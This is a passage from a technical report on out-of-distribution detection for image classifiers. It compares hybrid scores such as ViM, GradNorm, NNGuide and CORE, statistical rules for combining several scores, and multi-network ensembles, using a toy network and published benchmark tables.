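ViM catches B but accepts E, which log-sum-exp alone rejects. The constant α matches the averages of the two terms but not their spreads. Among ID inputs, the virtual logit has a standard deviation of about 3, while that of log-sum-exp is slightly below 1. The virtual logit therefore dominates the score, and E's low log-sum-exp has too little effect to get it rejected. A rule that rejected 2.5% of ID inputs on each term separately would catch both B and E. This problem should be smaller in real networks, because a length computed over hundreds of directions usually varies less, relative to its average, than a single feature does.

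On BiT, the combination worked well. These are the FPR95 values from 2022, in percent:

| OOD set | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 73.4 | 67.9 | 44.0 |
| Textures | 73.9 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| iNaturalist | 75.0 | 80.4 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 96.4 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| Average | 79.7 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

ViM accepted fewer OOD inputs than either energy or the residual alone on all four sets, at the same false-alarm rate of 5%, so the two were complementary on this network in the sense defined at the start. On ViT-B, ViM's average FPR95 was 18.1%, against 22.4% for energy and 30.2% for the residual. ImageNet-O consists of pictures selected because they fool detectors, which may favour scores that use more than the logits.

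The result did not carry over to every network. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores on a ResNet-50. ViM had a lower FPR95 than energy on textures (14.9% against 52.5%), but a higher one on iNaturalist (71.8% against 53.8%) and on the scenes of SUN (81.8% against 58.8%). On average over six datasets, ViM had a higher AUROC (84.0% against 79.8%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (65.9% against 64.8%).

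Wang and colleagues had already noticed that ViM gains less on OOD sets with small residuals. On BiT, the average residual was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest of the four sets. If OOD inputs have residuals similar to those of ID inputs, subtracting them only adds noise to the energy score.

### GradNorm: feature length times confidence

GradNorm starts from gradients but ends up as a product of two simple quantities. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, first measure how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They then compute how strongly this divergence would respond to small changes in the weights of the head. Its derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature i to class k is

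(p_k − 1/K) · z_i

Adding up the absolute values over all classes and features gives

GradNorm(x) = ‖z‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The second factor is large when the network strongly favours a few classes. No gradient has to be computed, since an ordinary forward pass provides both factors.

Huang and colleagues tested the factors separately on an ImageNet network, with four OOD sets:

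| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Distance of the output from uniform | 81.7% | 73.2% |
| Product of the two | 86.3% | 54.7% |

The product also had the lowest FPR95 on each set. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 45.3% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 29.0% for feature length and 26.8% for the output alone.

Multiplying by the feature length can also make detection worse. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, compared the scores on six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. The output factor alone averaged an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. The difference is small compared with the variation between pairings, but the length factor clearly brought no general improvement. They also point out that earlier work used gradients on the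 opposite assumption to GradNorm's, that unfamiliar inputs produce larger ones. They conclude that the gradients themselves are not what makes these methods work.

GradNorm depends on familiar inputs having longer feature vectors. In the toy network, B's odd feature adds to its total activation, which is higher than the ordinary cat's, so GradNorm scores B as more familiar, at 6.7 against 3.9. In *CORE*'s experiments, GradNorm's AUROC was 81.7% on a ResNet-50 but only 51.8% on ViT-B and 39.3% on the transformer Swin-B.

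### NNGuide: energy times similarity

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a different reason for combining the families. A classifier of cats and dogs might, for example, receive a picture of a fox. The picture's features may lie in the narrow gap between the two classes, where confidence is low but the nearest training pictures are close. They may also lie far from both classes, where confidence can be high even though no training picture is near. Each kind of score should therefore detect inputs that the other misses.

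Their method, NNGuide, multiplies energy by a similarity term:

NNGuide(x) = LSE(x) · (1/k) Σ_i s_i · cos(z_i, z)

Here z_i are the features of a stored training picture and s_i is its energy score. The sum runs over the k stored pictures with the largest s_i · cos(z_i, z), so a picture is chosen only if its features are similar to z and the network classified it with high confidence. Park and colleagues stored 1% of the training pictures and used k = 10.

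They compared the scores on four ImageNet networks. The FPR95 values below, in percent, are averages over five OOD sets:

| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| MobileNet | 88.7 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B | 38.4 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| RegNet | 24.7 | 31.3 | 16.5 |

NNGuide beat both scores on every network. Its similarity term differs somewhat from the nearest-neighbour score in the table, so the comparison is not an exact test of its two parts.

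Park and colleagues also prove that NNGuide gives a low score to inputs far from the stored pictures, but the proof requires a distance of at least 2 between feature vectors scaled to length 1. Such vectors can be at most 2 apart, and only when they point in opposite directions, which ReLU features cannot do because they are never negative. The cosine also ignores length, so NNGuide can still give too high a score to inputs whose very long features raise the energy score.

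NNGuide can do worse than energy alone when the nearest-neighbour score is poor. On ViT-B in *CORE*, the nearest-neighbour score did worse than chance with 1% of the training images. NNGuide had an FPR95 of 74.8% there, against 60.7% for energy alone.

### Splitting features by sign

Some newer hybrids sort an input's features by the weights of the head. CADRef (Zou et al.) subtracts the mean features of the predicted class from the input's features. It then separates the differences that raise the predicted class's logit from those that lower it, and rescales each group using a confidence score.

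Zou and colleagues worry that this relies too heavily on one class, which may be the wrong one. Their score, GAFD-CC, sorts each difference by the sign of the sum of that feature's weights over all classes. On ResNet-50, it had an average AUROC of 89.9%, compared with 89.2% for CADRef, and an FPR95 of 39.7%, compared with 40.7%.

These sums don't reliably reflect what the classifier has learned. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes the sums but not the predicted probabilities, and weight decay pushes the sums towards zero. If they end up close to zero, their signs may depend on small residual effects of training.

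### CORE: confidence plus the direction of the remainder

Yang, Kim and Bahk propose a simpler split in *CORE*. They take the weight vector w of the predicted class and divide the features into a part along w and a remainder perpendicular to it:

z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

ViM measures how long its residual is, whereas CORE uses the direction of the remainder. For each class c, it stores m_c, the average remainder of the training pictures scaled to length 1. The direction score of a new input with predicted class ŷ is

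DIR(x) = cos(z⊥, m_ŷ)

CORE puts this score and log-sum-exp on a common scale, using their means μ and standard deviations σ on ID training data, and adds them:

CORE(x) = (LSE(x) − μ_E) / σ_E + (DIR(x) − μ_D) / σ_D

The method stores one direction per class, which takes about 8 MB for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. About 13 images per class are enough to estimate the directions, since using all the training images improved the AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

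CORE cannot be applied to the original toy head. The remainders of the cats average to zero, so there is no direction to store. With the equivalent head whose rows sum to zero, (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), the stored direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2 for both classes:

| Input | Log-sum-exp | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| B, odd only in the ignored feature | 2.02 | 0.69 |
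| C, between the two classes | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| D, a cat and a dog together | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| E, weakly activated | 2.02 | −1.00 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | about 1.0 | about 0.9 |

Energy catches C and D, and the direction score catches B and E. Even if each score may reject only 2.5% of ID inputs, together they still catch all four. CORE's sum leaves C and D close to the threshold, because their ordinary direction partly makes up for their low confidence.

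In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk tested the sum and its parts on the five networks compared earlier. The last two columns compare FPR95 for energy alone and for the sum, and all figures except the correlations are in percent:

| Network and training data | AUROC, energy | AUROC, direction | AUROC, sum | Correlation on ID inputs | FPR95, energy | FPR95, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
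| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 | 67.7 | 51.2 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 | 44.8 | 37.2 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | – | 66.3 | 59.2 |

The sum has a higher AUROC than either part on all five networks, beating the better part by 1.8 to 3.6 points. The results are less consistent at the 5% false-alarm rate. On ViT-B, energy alone catches slightly more OOD inputs than the sum, although the sum's AUROC is five points higher. The sum also does worse than energy on some near-OOD sets. For ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its FPR95 is 83.7%, against 79.6% for energy. *CORE* gives no FPR95 for the direction score alone, so we cannot fully tell from these results whether the two scores are complementary by this report's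 definition.

The average AUROC of 84.9% is only 1.3 points above the 83.6% of Mahalanobis++, which uses features alone. Yang, Kim and Bahk combined the direction score with several logit-based scores, but did not combine Mahalanobis++ with energy. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the features and how much from adding a good feature-based score to a logit-based one.

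### Are the two parts independent?

Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the two scores fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. But energy depends on both parts. Only the predicted class's logit is unaffected by the remainder. For any other class k,

ℓ_k = w_kᵀz∥ + w_kᵀz⊥ + b_k

and the second term is usually not zero. On ViT-B with a full-rank head, every change in the remainder changes at least one logit, so the remainder is not simply what the classifier discards.

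*CORE* suggests that neural collapse would limit this overlap. But with 1,000 classes, neural collapse would make the weight vectors of any two classes almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −1/999, so the other 999 logits would depend on the features almost entirely through the remainder.

Perpendicular vectors also need not be statistically independent. If a point lies on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, a horizontal position of 0.6 means the vertical position must be 0.8 or −0.8, even though the two axes are perpendicular. Whether two scores are independent depends on how the inputs are distributed, so geometry alone cannot establish it.

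CORE's two parts had a correlation of 0.30 for ResNet-18 with house numbers as OOD inputs, and 0.40 for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-O. NNGuide's two parts overlapped much more on the same ResNet-18, with a correlation of 0.75. If these figures pool ID and OOD inputs, some correlation is inevitable, because any two useful scores tend to be lower for OOD inputs. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 80% and are independent and normally distributed with equal spread within each group. Pooling equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs still gives them a correlation of 0.26.

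The correlation between two scores is also a poor predictor of how much combining them helps. Yang, Kim and Bahk blame the high correlation of 0.49 for CORE's relatively weak ranking on WideResNet. But CORE's gain over the better of its two component scores is largest on that network, at 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 on ViT-B, where the correlation is only 0.07.

If energy and the direction score were fully independent, and again normally distributed with equal spread, together they would reach an AUROC of about 91% on ResNet-50. Their sum actually reached 86.7%. On all five networks, the sum falls roughly three to five points short of the estimate for independent scores. The comparison is rough, because the published figures are averages over eight OOD sets and real scores are not exactly normal.

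Yang, Kim and Bahk describe the sum as an "OR" rule, which flags an input if either score is unusual, but a strict OR rule would use the lower of the two standardised scores. In a sum, +2 on one score cancels −2 on the other. They tested a smooth version of the minimum, which is closer to a true OR, and its average AUROC was 83.8%, about a point below the sum. So letting high confidence make up for a slightly odd direction, or vice versa, seems to have helped on average.

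### ComboOOD: two feature-based scores

ComboOOD (2024) adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour score and uses no logits. In *CORE*'s tests, it had the highest AUROC on both CIFAR-100 networks, 87.7% and 85.1%, against 82.1% and 80.8% for CORE. Its average FPR95 over all five networks was also slightly lower than CORE's, 58.7% against 59.2%.

Its lead on CIFAR-100 comes mainly from a few OOD sets. On ResNet-18, it reached an AUROC of 97.9% for house numbers and 99.0% for LSUN scenes, compared with 89.5% and 85.6% for CORE. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which are closer to the known classes, it reached 76.3%, while plain energy reached 79.2%.

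On ImageNet, ComboOOD did much worse in the main comparison, with an AUROC of 71.2% on ViT-B, but those tests used only 1% of the training images as reference data. With 10%, it reached 83.2%, close to CORE's 85.1%, so much of its apparent weakness on transformers came from the small reference set.

Yang, Kim and Bahk found almost no correlation between ComboOOD's two parts on ResNet-18 (−0.06). They attribute this to the Mahalanobis part, which they say did no better than chance and added only noise. The result for house numbers makes that explanation doubtful, because the ordinary nearest-neighbour score reached 85.8% there and adding noise should not have raised it to 97.9%.

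The difference may come from the layers used. When comparing computational requirements, *CORE* mentions a competing combination that uses all the network's activation layers and stores both a nearest-neighbour index and an inverse covariance matrix. This description fits ComboOOD. Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that earlier layers often separate ID from OOD inputs better than the last one. If ComboOOD uses those layers, it has information that may be missing from both the logits and the final features, and its success on CIFAR-100 would be due more to the choice of layers than to the choice of two distances.

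## From 2022: combining finished scores by votes and statistical tests

ViM, NNGuide and CORE each combine two components in one formula. Another approach leaves the scores unchanged and merges their results afterwards, so it works with any number of scores from any family. Most methods of this kind come from statistics, where combining several tests into one decision is an old problem.

### Why raw scores do not simply add up

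In the toy network, MSP lies between 0.5 and 1, while the Mahalanobis scores of ordinary inputs average −3 with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Their sum is therefore almost the same as the Mahalanobis score alone. C, the input between the classes, gets −5.78 + 0.65 = −5.13. This is above the sum's threshold of about −7, so the sum accepts C, even though MSP alone rejects it.

CORE avoids this by dividing each part by its standard deviation. *Combine and Conquer* objects that scores also differ in the shape of their distributions, which the mean and standard deviation do not capture. If a score follows a Gaussian, about one ID input in 740 lies more than three standard deviations below the mean. If it has an exponential tail on that side, about one in 55 does.

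Converting scores to p-values, which depend only on rank, solves this problem. An input's p-value is the share of ID inputs that score the same or lower. For any continuous score, 5% of ID inputs have a p-value below 0.05, so p-values from different scores are on the same scale. The p-value is defined using only ID inputs, so it is not the probability that an input is ID.

In practice, developers estimate it from ID pictures that they hold out for this purpose. With n such pictures, one common estimate is

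p = (1 + number of held-out pictures that score as low or lower) / (1 + n)

If 6 of 999 held-out pictures score as low as the new one, p is 7/1000 = 0.007.

Two classical rules then merge the p-values. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest one by the number of scores and flags the input if the result is below 0.05. Fisher's rule adds up logarithms:

Fisher(x) = −2 Σ_i ln p_i

If the two scores are independent, this sum exceeds 9.5 for 5% of ID inputs. The table shows both rules applied to MSP and the Mahalanobis distance in the toy network. F is a new input with features (4, 0, 1.5), a cat whose third feature is moderately unusual.

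| Input | p-value, MSP | p-value, distance | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, very odd in the ignored feature | 0.5 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000001 | 34.2 |
| C, between the two classes | 0.0075 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 14.0 |
| E, weakly activated | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 16.8 |
| F, slightly odd in the ignored feature | 0.5 | 0.0293 | 0.0586 | 8.4 |

Both rules flag B, C and E, as the pair of stricter thresholds did earlier. But neither flags F, which the distance alone would have flagged at the 5% level.

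### The price of combining

The combined test misses F because each score needs a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms at 5%. With two scores, Bonferroni's rule accepts any input whose smallest p-value is between 0.025 and 0.05, including F.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how OOD inputs affect the scores. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show this with two independent scores, each following a standard Gaussian on ID inputs. In the table, OOD inputs shift the scores by one standard deviation or not at all. It gives the share of OOD inputs that each rule catches with 5% false alarms:

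| Effect of OOD inputs | Better single score | Sum of the scores | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both scores | 26% | 41% | 31% |
| Lower one, leave the other unchanged | 26% | 17% | 19% |
| Lower one, raise the other | 26% | 5% | 17% |

The sum is best when both scores fall together and useless when they move in opposite directions. Bonferroni's rule never fails completely, but it beats the better single score only in the first row. The comparison unfairly favors the single score in the other two rows, because a developer would not know in advance which score will respond.

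In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) propose a compromise between the two rules. They convert each p-value into a z-value, the point on a standard Gaussian with that share of the distribution below it. They assume that OOD inputs lower the average of every z-value by at least a small amount ε, and estimate the shifts that best fit the observed values. A z-value below −ε contributes −z²/2 to the combined score, while a higher one contributes only εz + ε²/2. One very low z-value therefore counts heavily, and a high one elsewhere can do little to cancel it. With z-values of −3 and 3 and an ε of 0.1, the plain sum is 0 but the combined score is about −4.2.

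Reehorst and Schniter report that their rule beats those of Fisher and Bonferroni, among others. They tested it on networks trained by contrastive learning specifically for OOD detection, so the result may not hold for scores from an ordinary classifier. Their rule also keeps the drawback of combining scores, since it still accepts F in the toy network when ε is close to zero and the threshold is set for independent scores.

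### A guarantee on false alarms

Haroush and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2022. They computed p-values for individual channels and layers of one convolutional network and combined them using Fisher's rule and a rule related to Bonferroni's. *Combine and Conquer* criticises the method for depending on that architecture and for ignoring the correlation between the tests.

Magesh and colleagues instead combine any set of scores and allow any kind of dependence between them. They use the estimate with the added 1s given above, known as a conformal p-value. For K scores and a permitted false-alarm rate α, their method works as follows:

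1. Compute the K p-values and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with α · i / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
3. Flag the input if at least one p-value is at or below its limit.

The sum of fractions in C protects against dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + ε allows for the limited number of held-out pictures. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value makes the detector more sensitive but requires more held-out data.

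Many conformal methods guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over the held-out sets a developer might draw, so an unlucky set could give a much higher rate. Magesh and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if the held-out set is large enough, the rate for the particular set drawn is at most α with probability 1 − δ over the draw. The developer chooses δ, and a smaller δ requires a larger set.

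The proof assumes that new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Magesh and colleagues held out 5,000 training images, which could score as more typical of ID data than new images if the network had already learned from them. The false-alarm rate still stayed within the bound in their experiments. There is no such guarantee for the share of OOD inputs that the rule catches, because nobody knows their distribution.

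The guarantee requires strict thresholds. With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, which Magesh and colleagues call conservative, the threshold for the smallest p-value is about 0.0015. One score can then trigger an alarm by itself only if at most 6 of the 5,000 held-out pictures score as low as the test picture, whereas Bonferroni's rule would allow 44.

Even so, the combination worked well. The table shows the percentage of OOD inputs detected by networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The Mahalanobis column already combines distances from four or five layers using the same rule.

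| Network and OOD inputs | Energy | Mahalanobis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, house numbers | 73.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-34, LSUN scenes | 81.2 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 42.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| DenseNet, LSUN scenes | 96.9 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet pictures | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |

In the last row, the share of missed inputs falls from 4.8% to 1.9%. Energy and the distances are therefore complementary there in this report's sense, although at a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 5%. In the second row, adding energy makes detection slightly worse. On networks trained on house numbers, adding energy never improved detection and lowered it by up to half a point.

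Magesh and colleagues also added Gram scores, which measure how far the correlations between a layer's channels depart from the range seen in training. Combining all three kinds of score on the DenseNet detected between 94.6% and 97.8% of each OOD set, compared with 42.4% to 96.9% for energy alone. Part of the improvement over earlier detectors comes from using more layers rather than more kinds of score. On the ResNet-34 with ImageNet pictures, merging the distances from five layers raised detection from 85.5% to 96.9% without any other kind of score.

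### Fourteen scores and correlated tests

*Combine and Conquer* merges 14 scores with Fisher's rule, including MSP, energy, ReAct, ViM, nearest neighbours and three scores based on distances or angles. Fisher's usual threshold assumes independent tests, but scores computed from the same input tend to be correlated. So in the toy network, the threshold of 9.5 rejects about 6% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

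The extreme case of dependence between scores is the same score entered twice. Fisher's sum is then −4 ln p, which exceeds 9.5 whenever p is below 0.093, so the detector rejects 9.3% of ID inputs. Brown's 1975 correction measures the mean and variance of the sum on ID data and fits a rescaled chi-squared distribution to them. For the duplicated score, this raises the threshold to 12.0 and brings the false-alarm rate back to exactly 5%. The correction doesn't change the order of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same.

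These are average AUROCs in percent over eight OOD sets, for two networks trained on ImageNet. MaxCos uses the same formula as CTM, the cosine score described earlier.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's rule, 14 scores | 89.8 | 96.1 |
| MaxCos | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| ReAct | 87.4 | 95.9 |
| ViM | 84.3 | 96.6 |
| MSP | 83.5 | 92.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6 | 96.8 |

On the ResNet-50, the combination beats every individual score on average, and on four of the eight OOD sets. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM are better than the combination on average. The main benefit of combining is that it reduces the risk of choosing a score that does badly on a given network. The Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average of all 14 scores on the ResNet-50 and the highest on the transformer, while the combination does well on both.

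The p-values contribute little to this result. On the ResNet-50, standardising the 14 scores and taking their mean gives 89.3%, only half a point less than Fisher's rule. Standardising removes differences in scale, which can ruin a sum, and the differences in shape that remain matter much less here.

A well-chosen subset of scores can outperform the full set. *Combine and Conquer* evaluated every possible subset. The best four on average for the ResNet-50 were GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos and the relative Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 91.4%. On the hardest OOD set, a slightly different four reached 79.7%, against 75.8% for all 14. But this search used the OOD test data, and the best subset for an easy OOD set shared only MaxCos with the best subset on average. Removing the weakest score did not always improve detection.

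### Twenty-eight scores and four rules

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched more widely. They started from 28 scores, which form 378 pairs, and compared four ways of merging them:

- In a majority vote, each score has its own threshold, set so that all the scores raise the same share of false alarms. The rule flags an input if at least half of them do. With two scores, one alarm is enough.
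- The joint distribution rule counts the held-out ID pictures that look at least as familiar as the input on every score at once. A large share means that the input is odd.
- The copula rule estimates the same share with a formula. It fits a simple distribution to each score and joins them with a copula, a function that describes how the scores depend on one another.
- The quantile rule treats each picture's scores as a point in space. It matches the held-out pictures to points on nested spheres so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Pictures matched to an outer sphere count as odd, and a new picture gets the average level of its five nearest held-out pictures.

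Average results can hide a weakness in the joint distribution rule. B's MSP is ordinary, so at most half of the ID pictures can look more familiar than B on both MSP and distance, however extreme its distance is. If the two scores were independent, the rule could flag only inputs with a share above 0.70 to keep false alarms at 5%. It would therefore flag C, with a share of 0.87, but accept B and E. B would still rank as odder than about 85% of ID inputs, which helps AUROC but not a detector set to a 5% false alarm rate. The copula rule has the same limit, because a joint share cannot exceed the share for either score alone.

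To find larger sets, Novello and colleagues evaluated 1,000 random sets of up to four scores and used a regression to identify the scores that most often appeared in good sets. They also tried a beam search, which repeatedly extends the three best sets found so far. Sets of more than four scores brought no further gain and sometimes did worse.

The table shows AUROCs in percent for sets found by the regression. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

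| Known classes and OOD group | Best single score | Majority vote | Copula | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

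Combining scores gains up to 4.5 points on the near group of ImageNet-200. On the near group of CIFAR-10, the results of all rules and search methods range from 0.5 points below the best single score to 0.4 points above it. The choice of rule matters less than the choice of scores. For larger sets, the best copula was the one that assumes independence and multiplies the shares, so modelling the dependence between scores brought no benefit.

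Most of the best sets found by beam search with the copula rule mix the families. All six contain a feature-based or hybrid score. Three also contain a score computed from the unmodified logits, and two more contain logit-based scores only combined with activation shaping. For the far group of CIFAR-100, the best set consisted of nearest neighbours, Gram, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ODIN with ReAct, and the AUROC rose from 86.6% to 90.7%. A score that is weak alone can still be useful in a set. Two of the four scores in the best set for the near group of ImageNet-200 had individual AUROCs of only 72% and 59%.

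These results are AUROCs, so they don't establish how many more OOD inputs a set catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Choosing the scores without OOD data

Novello and colleagues split each OOD collection in half, chose the sets of scores on one half and tested them on the other. This prevents a set from winning just because it suits particular pictures. But both halves come from the same collections, so the search could still favour scores that suit, for example, textures and house numbers. The gains are therefore realistic for a developer who already has samples of the OOD inputs that will arrive, but probably too optimistic for one who doesn't.

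Novello and colleagues also tried proxy data, pictures outside the known classes from different collections than the test pictures. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of ImageNet. They used the proxy data to make shortlists of 9 to 18 sets, then picked the best set on each shortlist with the real OOD validation data, so even this experiment depended on OOD samples.

The shortlists worked better for near than for far OOD inputs. With the copula rule and sets found by the regression, the AUROC on the near group of ImageNet-200 was 86.6%, still 2.8 points above the best single score. On the far group it was 92.6%, slightly below the best single score. The joint distribution rule lost more on the far group of CIFAR-100, where it reached 82.4% with proxy data and 88.0% with real OOD data, compared with 86.6% for the best single score. One plausible reason for the difference between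 near and far inputs is that other ImageNet classes resemble near OOD inputs more than they resemble textures.

*Combine and Conquer* avoids this selection by using all available scores. This performs somewhat worse than the best subset, but the developer doesn't have to guess what the OOD inputs will look like.

### More than one network

Scores from the same family can complement each other when they come from different networks. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) applies one score to several networks. If rejection by any one network were enough to reject an input, seven independent networks that each reject 5% of ID inputs would together reject 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of them.

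The ZODE method sorts the p-values and flags an input if, for any i, the i-th smallest of m is at most 5% · i/m. With seven networks, one p-value below 0.7% is enough to flag an input, as are two below 1.4%. The proof that ID inputs pass at least 95% of the time assumes independent networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, between 94.9% and 95.1% of ID images passed.

For nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, using seven networks instead of the best single one cut the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 11.0% to 3.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 fell from 38.8% to 18.3%. This improvement relied only on differences between networks in depth, architecture and training loss, and used no logits.

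On ImageNet, Xue and colleagues had to set the nominal false-alarm rate to 6.5% to get an actual rate of about 5%. Combining five networks then lowered the average FPR95 from 36.5% to 28.1%, though the best single network still did slightly better on pictures of places. For four of the five networks, Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that gave the lowest FPR, which may make the result look better than it is.

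*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an estimate of how many of the networks classify an input as in-distribution. If few do, the rule becomes less strict. Using seven networks of the same types for CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average FPR95 of 3.3%. Both methods run every network on every input, so seven networks take several times the computation of one.

READ, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, combines a classifier with an autoencoder. In the description by Novello and colleagues, it adds a score from the classifier's hidden features to one from the autoencoder's:

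READ(x) = s_classifier(x) + λ · s_autoencoder(x)

The constant λ sets the autoencoder's weight in the sum, so it has to correct for any difference in scale. The autoencoder can supply information that the classifier has discarded, but it also reconstructs simple unfamiliar pictures well, which makes them look more familiar in the sum.

### Other kinds of shift, and mistakes on known classes

Most of these tests use new classes as OOD inputs. *Combine and Conquer* also tested cartoons, paintings and other unusual renderings of known ImageNet classes. It compared windows of three pictures with a reference window of ordinary ones. With the ResNet-50, Fisher's rule reached an AUROC of 94.3% on these renderings, against 92.2% for the best single scores. On photographs of new classes, the gap was only 0.2 points. GradNorm's AUROC was 67.4% on the new classes but 49.7%, no better than guessing,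 on the renderings, so testing on one kind of shift is not enough.

In 2023, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested detectors on five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial changes, synthetic images, corruptions and pictures that show several classes. Detectors that did well on new classes performed inconsistently on the others. They therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the scores of ID pictures and flagged inputs whose combination of scores was improbable. Such a model can also reject an input with an unusually high score, which counts as a sign of familiarity under Fisher's and Bonferroni's rules.

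A deployed classifier may need to reject its own mistakes on known classes as well as new classes. Softmax scores are good at catching mistakes, but a feature-based score can rank a correctly classified picture below a misclassified one. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC in 2022 to add information from the features without disturbing the softmax ranking more than necessary. With MSP as the softmax score and a second score S₂ from the features, it is

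SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂(x) − a)))

The constant a is three standard deviations below the ID average of S₂, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. For an input with an ordinary S₂, the second factor is close to 1, so the combined score depends almost entirely on MSP. If S₂ is far below a, the factor becomes very large and lowers the combined score.

In the toy network, if S₂ is minus the absolute value of the third feature, SIRC gives the ordinary cat a score of −0.02, C −0.36 and B −5.0. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about −0.17, so SIRC rejects C because of its softmax probability and B because of its features. It accepts F at −0.05, since F's third feature is only slightly beyond the point where the second factor starts to matter. It also accepts E, whose third feature is ordinary and whose MSP equals the cat's.

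## 2022 to 2026: can a classifier trained on known classes recognise unknown ones?

Most of the scores combined so far come from a classifier trained only on known classes. If it did not learn what separates those classes from unknown ones, combining its scores cannot make up for that. Theorists have studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone, and Li and colleagues have tested what ordinary classifiers learn in practice.

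### What familiar data can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. A problem is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error, whichever of the permitted distributions the data come from. In OOD detection, the algorithm receives only ID examples, but its error also includes accepting OOD inputs.

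Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to recognise unknown classes for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. Overlap between the two distributions is enough to prevent it. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. If α is the share of test inputs that are OOD, a detector that accepts everything up to 2 has an error of α/2, and one that accepts only inputs below 1 has an error of (1 − α)/2. These errors are 45% and 5% when 90% of test inputs are OOD, and 5% and 45% when 10% are. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

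Knowing α would not solve the general problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Different kinds of OOD input can require opposite rankings of the same two inputs, and ID data cannot show which ranking will be needed.

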